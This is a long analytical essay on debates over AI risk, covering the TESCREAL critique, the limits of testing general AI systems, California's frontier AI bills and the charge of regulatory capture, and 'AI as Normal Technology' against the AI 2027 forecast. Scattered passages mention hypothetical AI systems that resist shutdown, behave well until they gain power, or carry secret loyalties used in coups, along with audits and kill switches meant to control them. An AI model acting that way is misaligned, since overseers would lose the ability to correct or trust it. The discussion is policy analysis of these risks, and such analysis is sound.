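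Fear of AGI has also been a reason to build it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a misaligned AGI would by default end in doom, but he still wanted people to build an aligned one. Musk, an early backer of DeepMind, became alarmed after Google bought it and helped to found OpenAI. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic. In Gebru's account, the founders of each new laboratory thought they should be the ones to save humanity from somebody else's AGI. Her account fits the history of those companies fairly well. It also explains why people who seem sincerely frightened of AGI keep starting companies to build it, which the charge that their warnings are marketing can't explain.

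The account works much less well for people who want to stop AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, wants to halt it indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The comparison is favorable to Gebru and Torres, but it shows the limits of their label, because knowing that someone believes in elections doesn't help predict how they will vote.

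Scholars of religion had noticed the pattern of upheaval and paradise earlier. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws on Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" and finds the same pattern in Jewish and Christian traditions. The resemblance may help explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show whether the story is true. Forecasts of rising seas also resemble the flood story in Genesis, and scientists check them by measuring sea level.

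### What an origin can show

Where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. Huxley was also the first director-general of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, and few people conclude that wildlife conservation is a eugenic project. Galton helped to invent modern statistics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, links to an article on how eugenics shaped the field, yet Gebru's own research on biased facial recognition depends on statistics.

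A researcher's beliefs about posthumans don't affect whether their method for catching an AI model's lies works, but some critics of AI safety research reason as if they did. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the dispute, reports that some ethics researchers think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on preventing misalignment.

Silva and Oduro, who adopt the genealogy in their study of conference papers, write that safety research's neglect of anti-Black racism is "not an accident" but a feature of the movement's roots. They also cite Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who criticize AI ethics for its own origins in Western philosophy, but they do not reject AI ethics for that reason. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of millenarianism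 to twentieth-century disputes over Christian theology, though that origin doesn't refute them either.

An idea's origins matter more when people are choosing goals than when they are settling questions of fact. Gebru and Torres say their target is a "normative framework", which is a set of values. Galton's views have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, because that is a question of fact. But the decision to create successors more intelligent than ourselves depends partly on values, and anyone considering it can learn from what happened when earlier reformers ranked people by intelligence and tried to produce better ones.

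Torres, who was a longtermist for years, has given three reasons for leaving. They began reading scholars who were not white men, found the philosophical arguments about future populations weaker than they had hoped, and read about utopian movements that became violent. Torres asks what means could be ruled out if the end is paradise. The last two reasons would count against longtermism regardless of where its ideas came from.

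Brennan replies that almost nobody acts on the alarming thought experiments. Philosophers generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, is an awkward case for this reply, though Brennan says the movement universally condemned him.

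### Whom the label covers

James Hughes, who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have called the TESCREAL label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments". They want a left-wing futurism, and they discussed alternatives to "bourgeois" futurism on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Left-wing futurists are hard to fit into a group of ideologies that is said to serve billionaires.

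Some critics of the industry have similar doubts. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of what people mean by AGI, lists Gebru and Torres among sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which criticises the beliefs of AI executives, notes that longtermism can lead people either to oppose the pursuit of AGI or to justify it.

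Gebru and Torres anticipated this objection. According to Globaia, their claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and they accept that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views. Many people working on AI are unaware of any connection.

In conversation they have claimed more. Gebru said in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not been part of the TESCREAL bundle. She linked Bengio's new fear of extinction to a talk with Max Tegmark, and Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She wondered whether scientists like Bengio wanted to feel important. If insiders fear AI because of their ideology, and outsiders who fear it must have picked up the ideology from an insider, then nobody's fear could count as evidence against the theory.

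Worrying about extinction doesn't require longtermism either. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means 80 million deaths on average, without counting future people. Bill McKibben published a book against re-engineering human beings twenty years before he signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is right about whether to fear AI, but philosophy does affect what people do about it. Someone who counts 10⁵⁸ future lives might take that as a reason to build AGI, or to wait for centuries until it is safe.

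Finally, Brennan attributes Torres's criticism to "a complete rejection of technological progress", since Torres has called for slowing or halting innovation. This is another argument from origins, and it doesn't apply to Gebru, who wants people to build technology of a particular kind. The history she and Torres tell explains a good deal about who founded the AI companies, but it is little help in judging whether people are right to fear AI, because the engineering argument doesn't depend on it.

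### A product with no stated use

Gebru trained as an engineer. In an interview summarised by Ben Crowell (2023), she said that every component of a microphone comes with specifications, such as the temperatures it can tolerate, whereas AI developers put together models and data and pass them on for others to use for any purpose. She and colleagues had earlier proposed that every dataset come with a similar datasheet.

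Suppose a firm sells a phone app that detects one disease in cassava plants. The firm says the app works on photographs taken in daylight in East African fields and misses fewer than one diseased leaf in a hundred. Testers can check the claim by photographing 300 diseased leaves chosen at random from such fields. An app that missed one in a hundred would detect the disease in all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence for the firm's claim. If a farmer then points the app at maize, the firm can answer that it never said the app worked on maize.

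The calculation is valid only if the 300 leaves are a fair sample of the leaves that farmers will photograph. If a firm sells a chatbot that can help with anything, testers have no list of all possible tasks from which to draw 300 cases. They can give the chatbot law exams and medical questions, and its scores will be evidence about questions of that sort. The scores won't show how it advises a parent whose child has swallowed a battery, or what it does once connected to a bank account.

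It's also hard to say what would count as failure, because the right answer to a question about a poison depends on whether a toxicologist or a murderer is asking. Nor can the firm easily call any of these uses improper, because it advertised all of them. Meta had this problem in 2022 with its Galactica model, which it said could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users got the model to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

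Gebru and Torres also emphasize the disagreement over what AGI means. So does the engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whom AI Now Institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics* quotes as calling the concept too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". But the unclear definition is a smaller problem than the lack of a stated use. Even if everyone adopted OpenAI's definition, under which AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, testers would still have to find a fair sample of that work.

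For many ordinary uses, a general AI system doesn't need to be tested on everything it could do. Nobody tests a laptop for every possible use, and doctors start work after exams that cover a fraction of what they will meet. A hospital can also test a general chatbot on the one job it has in mind, such as drafting discharge letters. These arguments are less reassuring about an agent that can choose its own steps, because a laptop doesn't do that, and people have centuries of experience of how doctors go wrong.

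Testers can instead look for particular dangers, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, as AI firms do under their safety frameworks. These tests can show that a system is dangerous much more reliably than they can show that it is safe, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

Some of the safety researchers whom Gebru and Torres criticise have the same worry. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where many such researchers publish, considers an AI that could "found, run, and staff innovative companies" for years without human help. Nobody could safely recreate those conditions in a test. Engineers call such a gap between test and use a distribution shift, and they need a deep understanding of the system to predict what will happen after one. The post's author doubts that such an AI would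 be a language model, but the difficulty would be the same if it were.

Gebru and Torres expect systems sold as all-knowing to fail, whereas the safety researchers fear that AGI will work. Neither side thinks present tests could show in advance which will happen. Most arguments against AI hype get weaker as systems improve, but the argument about testing gets stronger, because people give more capable systems more kinds of work.

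Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Some campaigners against superintelligence similarly ask for powerful tools instead of autonomous general-purpose systems. Companies that take this approach may struggle to attract investors. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although large models performed poorly in those languages.

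The engineering argument shows that existing tests can't support a maker's claim that a general system is safe, and that sceptics about catastrophe can't rely on those tests for reassurance either. It doesn't prove that such a system will do harm, but it is a reason to give these systems narrower jobs and fewer permissions than they seem able to handle until somebody finds a better way to test them.

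## California's frontier AI bills and the charge of regulatory capture

Between 2024 and 2026 California's legislature passed four bills meant to make somebody check the most advanced AI systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the other three. Many critics of AI hype think that the industry issues its warnings in order to get laws of this kind. Their charge of regulatory capture has three steps:

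1. AI firms describe their products as uniquely dangerous.
2. They present themselves as the only people competent to manage the danger.
3. Governments adopt rules that suit those firms, because the rules burden smaller rivals, exempt present harms or replace legal liability with self-policing.

The economist George Stigler set out the general theory in 1971, arguing that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Complying with a rule can cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. If audits and lawyers cost $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million.

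In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 Noema essay, James O'Sullivan applies a broader version of the regulatory capture charge to AI. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. He says governments meanwhile neglect people like the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by software. He notes that President Biden's executive order was broad but applied its strictest requirements to models above a computing threshold.

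O'Sullivan also thinks that companies drop the warnings when the warnings start to cost them money. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to put the company's mission first, fired Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Altman returned, and the board members who had resisted him left.

The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls the promise of AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If AGI is only months away, and one company will build it if another doesn't, objections look petty. The institute's remedies in *A Roadmap for Action* include organising workers and treating AI as a question of power instead of progress.

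The guardians O'Sullivan describes want little regulation, while the firms Stigler describes want a lot. If a firm's support for a bill and its opposition to one both count as capture, no lobbying record could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask which firms wanted which rules.

| Bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million and took over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similar harm | Vetoed, September 2024 |
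| SB 53 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 |
| SB 813 | Auditors who want the state to designate them as expert | Show expertise and independence; AI firms need not hire them | Signed, September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register, avoid conflicts of interest, keep reports for ten years | Signed, September 2026 |

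### The bill that the largest firms fought

SB 1047 was the strictest of the four. It would have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed it, and OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. A political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

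Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for changes, above all to limit the state's power to enforce the safety rules before any harm had happened. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of them, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Most of this doesn't fit the charge of capture. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, yet their companies fought a bill based on the danger that statement described. Start-ups were well below the bill's thresholds, so the burden would have fallen on the richest firms. Anthropic's amendments fit the charge better, because a firm that had warned of disaster persuaded a legislator to weaken a bill meant to prevent one. O'Sullivan could also say that a company can give general warnings for free but has to spend money to meet a specific legal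 duty. That would explain the lobbying, but the warnings still would not have won the firms a law they wanted.

Opponents of safety legislation also made the charge of capture. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared AI safety campaigners to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase for alliances like the one between Baptists, who wanted bars closed on moral grounds, and the bootleggers who would gain the bars' customers. Investors who stood to gain from having no rules were using much the same argument as the industry's left-wing critics.

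Those critics took no common position on SB 1047. Marcus supported it. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, says they treat it as an example of overly aggressive safety law. Bender, Gebru and the AI Now Institute were not prominent on either side. The bill led to the largest fight so far over whether an American state could hold AI firms to a duty of care, yet the critics who most wanted firms held responsible left that fight mainly to people whose fears they dismissed. Ignoring a bill about mass casualties is consistent if one thinks the scenario is a fantasy.

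In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. Critics of AI hype often make a similar argument. In this case, Newsom used it to justify a veto that the largest firms had asked for.

### Publishing a plan

SB 53 dropped the duty of care, the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes it as very relaxed, because developers write their own safety standards and may change them if they do so openly and in good faith. The state can fine a firm up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest firm subject to all the rules.

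Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Meta did not, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let firms comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. Several technology trade groups opposed it. So most of the industry was unenthusiastic even about this law, though it looks more like capture than SB 1047 did. Firms set the standards, and the law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or injures at least 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which excludes a hiring program that rejects thousands of disabled applicants.

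Some of the people pressing California to enforce SB 53 fear catastrophe. The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, alleges that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. Johnston also told Dispatches that, as far as he could tell, xAI had published no safety evaluations for Grok 4.2. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the largest systems, thinks OpenAI was testing whether the state would act, and her group has asked California's attorney general to investigate. If the state does nothing, SB 53 will leave companies to police themselves much more than its text does.

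California has also legislated on present harms. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* lists state laws on deepfakes, children's online safety and automated decisions. At the end of September 2026, Newsom signed new protections for workers, which the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes as the first of their kind in the country. These laws may be too weak, but the legislature did not have to choose between them and SB 53.

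The clearest case of an industry removing protection against present harms comes from Colorado. According to MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, the state's AI Act has lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its compulsory impact assessments. More than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to remove them. Their kind of lobbying works without any talk of extinction, and MacCleery compares their methods with those of the tobacco and gun lobbies, which complained of a patchwork of state laws while making sure that any federal substitute did little.

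### A shield against lawsuits

The first version of SB 813 was very close to what the critics describe. California's attorney general would have appointed private organisations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, the victim could have won damages only if the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer. The company would also have had a reason not to investigate the problems, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional. Certifiers would have competed for clients, and strict certifiers would have tended to lose them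 to lenient ones.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, believed that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to be certifiers. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. The attorney general would have had to appoint at least one certifier and could not have changed any certifier's plan.

But the AI industry was not behind this version either. Fathom and 21 individuals supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, partly because the certifiers had to be independent of the industry and might leave out its views. Lawyers for injured consumers, children's advocates and campaigners for fairer technology also opposed it, because of the immunity.

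The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the 2023 pause letter at length in its analysis and concluded that "potentially existential risks" warranted stronger incentives to take care, not immunity. The campaigners likewise listed catastrophic risks beside scams and discrimination as reasons to keep developers liable. Opponents of the bill, which replaced liability with private certification, therefore used talk of catastrophe to defend liability, although on the critics' theory such talk should have helped the bill.

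They largely won. By May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence to the contrary. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January 2026 version, still sponsored by Fathom, that would have set up a state standards commission. The legislature later dropped the commission as well.

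SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, doesn't require any AI firm to undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a firm over harm from its system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but that an audit might help the defendant. The audited firm may pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

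AB 1405, the companion law, sets rules for auditors. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited system in the previous year. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said California could not let the industry "grade its own homework". But the laws let firms decline an audit, so firms can still assess their own systems instead.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills this time. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still being prepared. OpenAI had fought compulsory audits in 2024 and accepted voluntary ones two years later, as the theory of regulatory capture would predict. SB 813 also fits the theory in that the working groups that help set standards must include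 engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, whereas the state need only consult labour and consumer groups "as appropriate".

OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, which could be stricter than California's or could replace them with something weaker. In March 2026 the White House had published a framework that, MacCleery reports, urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and protect developers from liability. Critics of AI hype and those who fear catastrophe both oppose overriding state laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified in the House against an earlier attempt to block them, and PauseAI campaigns against federal pre-emption.

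Newsom later reconsidered some of what he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026, he ordered officials and outside experts to advise him by mid-November on placing auditors inside AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism.

### Self-policing and existing law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leading AI companies at the White House. Attendees included Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and promised a great deal of self-policing.

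The accord fits the third step of the charge better than any of the California laws. Executives had warned of disaster, and the government responded by letting them supervise themselves. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, called the accord "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). In her opinion article *Slippery slop*, Khan recalls that Meta began to govern itself in about 2018, with measures that she thinks were meant to forestall government scrutiny. Years later, she writes, jury trials revealed that the company had hidden evidence of serious harm to children.

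Defenders of self-regulation describe the motive in nearly the same way. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government knows enough to write the rules, so the companies will have to. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that firms adopt voluntary rules partly to "stave off federal or state intervention". He considers this a useful incentive because effective self-regulation reduces the need for government intervention. If the voluntary rules don't work, though, firms will have avoided regulation without reducing the need for it.

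Gebru made the charge of capture two days after the accord. She says in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) that executives are marketing faulty systems as "superpowerful" and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid being "liable through existing laws". Khan identifies these laws as product liability for defective goods, negligence for carelessness, consumer protection for unfair or deceptive practices, and criminal law against breaking into someone else's computers. Judges have already let several lawsuits against AI companies go ahead.

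Gebru and Khan are right that a new technology doesn't suspend old laws, and the accord did not repeal any. Negligence law is particularly useful here because it requires reasonable care, so a defendant can be liable for harm it did not intend, as a careless driver can. In *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout complains that many people accept OpenAI's claim that it did not intend various harms as if that settled the matter.

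Existing law may not be enough. It is generally enforced after someone has been hurt, and victims need evidence that companies may hold. It also gives outsiders no general right to test a model before its release. Khan herself wants Congress to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors also called for new laws on labelling and disclosure. Her complaint is best understood as an objection to letting companies police themselves instead of holding them liable, and that objection is convincing.

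Enforcement also depends on whether regulators are willing to act. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed an investigation into companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Khan doubts that it will act seriously against executives who have private lunches with the president. According to Fakti, Gebru told CNN that treating AI as a matter of national security can take decisions about it out of public debate.

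Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed something between the accord and a public regulator. He wants a government agency to supervise a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that American stockbrokers must join and that can fine them. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, which may be a reason for caution. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would prefer an expert public agency with a remit beyond frontier models. They argue that AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and personal data, which Congress never properly regulated. They say rules for a few frontier firms may be necessary but would not address those problems.

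### Warnings larger than the remedies

Some people who take the warnings seriously complain that the firms ask for too little. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, its editor Shakeel Hashim examines Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay describes rogue superintelligence, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeover, and says powerful AI may be only one or two years away. To address the danger of losing control, Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws such as SB 53. Binding rules could follow once those laws had produced evidence.

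Hashim doubts that waiting would leave enough time to regulate. California passed SB 53, a light transparency law, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, so it's hard to see how governments would draft, pass and enforce a much stricter law within a year or so. Amodei's reason for waiting was that premature rules could become "safety theater" and that laws are difficult to undo. That would be a good argument if he expected powerful AI in twenty years, but it fits poorly with his own shorter forecast.

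Hashim also accuses Anthropic of watering down bills and of seeking investment from undemocratic countries while warning about their power. He thinks Amodei may believe what he says but also want his company to look reasonable. As a result, Hashim writes, people can easily dismiss the warnings as hype. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar criticism of the whole industry to Dispatches. He said that chief executives talk about safety while their lobbyists say something else in Washington, and that some of them fund campaigns against candidates who care about extinction.

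This complaint is almost the reverse of the charge of capture. The capture theory holds that firms exaggerate the danger to get the rules they want, while Hashim thinks that the danger is real and that firms should want much stronger rules. Either account can explain why a company's warnings go further than its proposals, so we can't use that gap to decide which is right. But the gap does show that an executive's forecast is a poor guide to what his company will support.

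Amodei's position has since changed. By June 2026 he was asking for "more serious and binding regulation", comparable to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs. Altman's position has changed less, if at all. In October he recommended a "lighter touch" to Politico, saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. Most regulators accept some risk, but Altman was recommending this after signing the statement that warned of extinction from AI.

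According to Khan, Amodei also proposed in September 2026 that the government exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could agree to slow down. Khan calls this letting them police themselves, and the companies could also use the exemption to protect their profits. But O'Sullivan complains that each company justifies its speed by pointing to less careful competitors, and an agreement to slow down would remove that excuse. So would a law that set the same limits for every company, and it wouldn't require the public to trust a private agreement.

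### Who would hold the power

O'Sullivan suggests that people who fear catastrophe overlook the companies' power. Some do, but many regard concentrated power as one of the catastrophes. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, told Dispatches that even if someone made superintelligence obey, it might "concentrate power into the hands of a few". Johnston thinks that AI could escape control, but that conflict between states and the concentration of power are more likely.

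*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most extreme version. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle. A head of state might openly replace staff with systems loyal to him personally. A developer might train secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts, or a small group might keep the best systems for planning and hacking to itself. The paper proposes that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems and that auditors look for hidden loyalties.

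The AI Now Institute's concern does not depend on AI that capable, because a firm that owns the data centres, holds the government contracts and pays the lobbyists is already powerful. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes a position between the two. He thinks fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed political and economic risks, but also that AI could automate mental work on a scale that makes it unlike earlier technologies. Ohm thinks concentrated power could cause catastrophe as well as compete with it for attention. He argues that AGI might do runaway harm because a small number of investors would profit from it.

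The two camps disagree most about licensing. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and this proposal raised more suspicion of capture than any other. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against it, and they generally prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. MIRI goes further than Altman and proposes a registry of AI chips and an international treaty to halt the most advanced development. A treaty would stop the leading firms too, so it would not favour them, but it would give great power to whoever enforced it. None of California's four laws and bills requires a developer to get a licence.

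Both camps are internally divided over open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't recall a published model, so many people who fear misuse want to restrict the most dangerous ones. That leaves the developer in sole control, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Some critics hope that open models will weaken the large firms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and two colleagues have argued that this effect is much smaller than advertised, because few people can afford the computing power to build on the models. As a compromise, SB 1047 would have required a shutdown mechanism only for copies under the developer's control. Supporters of open models still feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with copies outside their control.

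The two sides come closest to agreeing about liability, as they did in 2023, and SB 1047 would have strengthened it for the worst harms. But lawsuits deter a company only up to the value of what it can lose. A firm worth $10 billion has no more to fear from a lawsuit over a $1 trillion disaster than from one over a $10 billion disaster, because either would bankrupt it. People who expect disasters on that scale therefore want someone to inspect the systems beforehand. Khan's proposal for compulsory testing would do that and also help a patient or job applicant whose claim is far too small to bankrupt a company.

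## AI as Normal Technology against the AI 2027 forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing AI developers because of a general theory about how technology changes society. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Other critics of AI hype mostly ask why people fear catastrophe, or argue that AI systems don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will become far more capable, but argue that people can still control it.

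"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that its effects will take decades to unfold, and that governments should treat it as they have treated other powerful tools. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The paper's theory is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, because it holds that people can choose to keep AI normal.

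Two weeks before the essay came out, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and soon has superintelligence. One ending is human extinction, and the other is a permanent concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the group's later work, say that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice-President JD Vance. The two pieces appeared close together by coincidence, but readers have compared them ever since.

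### Four stages with separate speeds

Scholars of technology distinguish invention (discovering a principle), innovation (making products that use it) and diffusion (the spread of those products). Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into two stages, because people can use a product for years before they reorganise their work around it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the resulting four stages with software.

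| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | AI code editors | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

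The last stage is usually the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took them 40 years to work out that electricity could power a machine anywhere in the factory, which let them lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and dismissed workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that applications can be slow to develop too, because some skills can't be learned in a laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to show that each improvement worked in slightly harder traffic before they could collect the data for the next one. New medicines and economic policies also require trials on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may run those trials.

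As evidence of slow adoption, "AI as Normal Technology" cites Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in unexpected ways. A tool for detecting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Generative AI was also used less than its number of users suggested. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

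If benefits and harms arise when people deploy an AI system rather than when a laboratory builds it, then a sudden advance is less alarming, because companies, regulators and users would still have several chances to decide what to do with it.

### Intelligence, power and control

The second part of the essay replaces intelligence with power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but can do far more, because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, AI is another such tool, so it can increase human power as well as its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most future work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems.

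Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can surpass people by much at most tasks. Chess rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at. But no amount of calculation will predict next year's weather to the day, and medical research has to wait for trial results. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

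"AI as Normal Technology" also argues for forms of control that don't depend on an AI system having good goals. It describes many ordinary methods that fall between locking a system away and having someone approve its every step, including audits before release, monitoring during use, and giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The paper supports alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, but argues that a model often can't tell what its user is up to. The same email might be honest marketing or an attempt to steal passwords. A model could judge better if it knew a great deal about the user, but then a hacker could steal that information. Email filters and secure browsers protect people whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

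Part three applies this reasoning to four kinds of danger.

- Accidents are mainly for developers and the organisations that deploy AI to prevent, with regulation where the incentives are too weak.
- An arms race in the deployment of AI is a real worry, but one that regulators can deal with sector by sector. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis.
- Misuse calls for defences at the places where attackers strike, as with email filters.
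- Catastrophic misalignment is unlikely, because a system would have to do well at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, and one that took orders too literally would fail early.

The last argument works against a system that makes obvious mistakes, but it is much weaker against one that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, which is closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. "AI as Normal Technology" also leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap in its account of arms races.

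In the final part, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists the four kinds they propose: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political capacity for defence, taking measures that help no matter what AI turns out to be, and taking measures that assume people remain in control. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous technology from spreading, which they think is unworkable and would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

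### The AI Futures Project's reply

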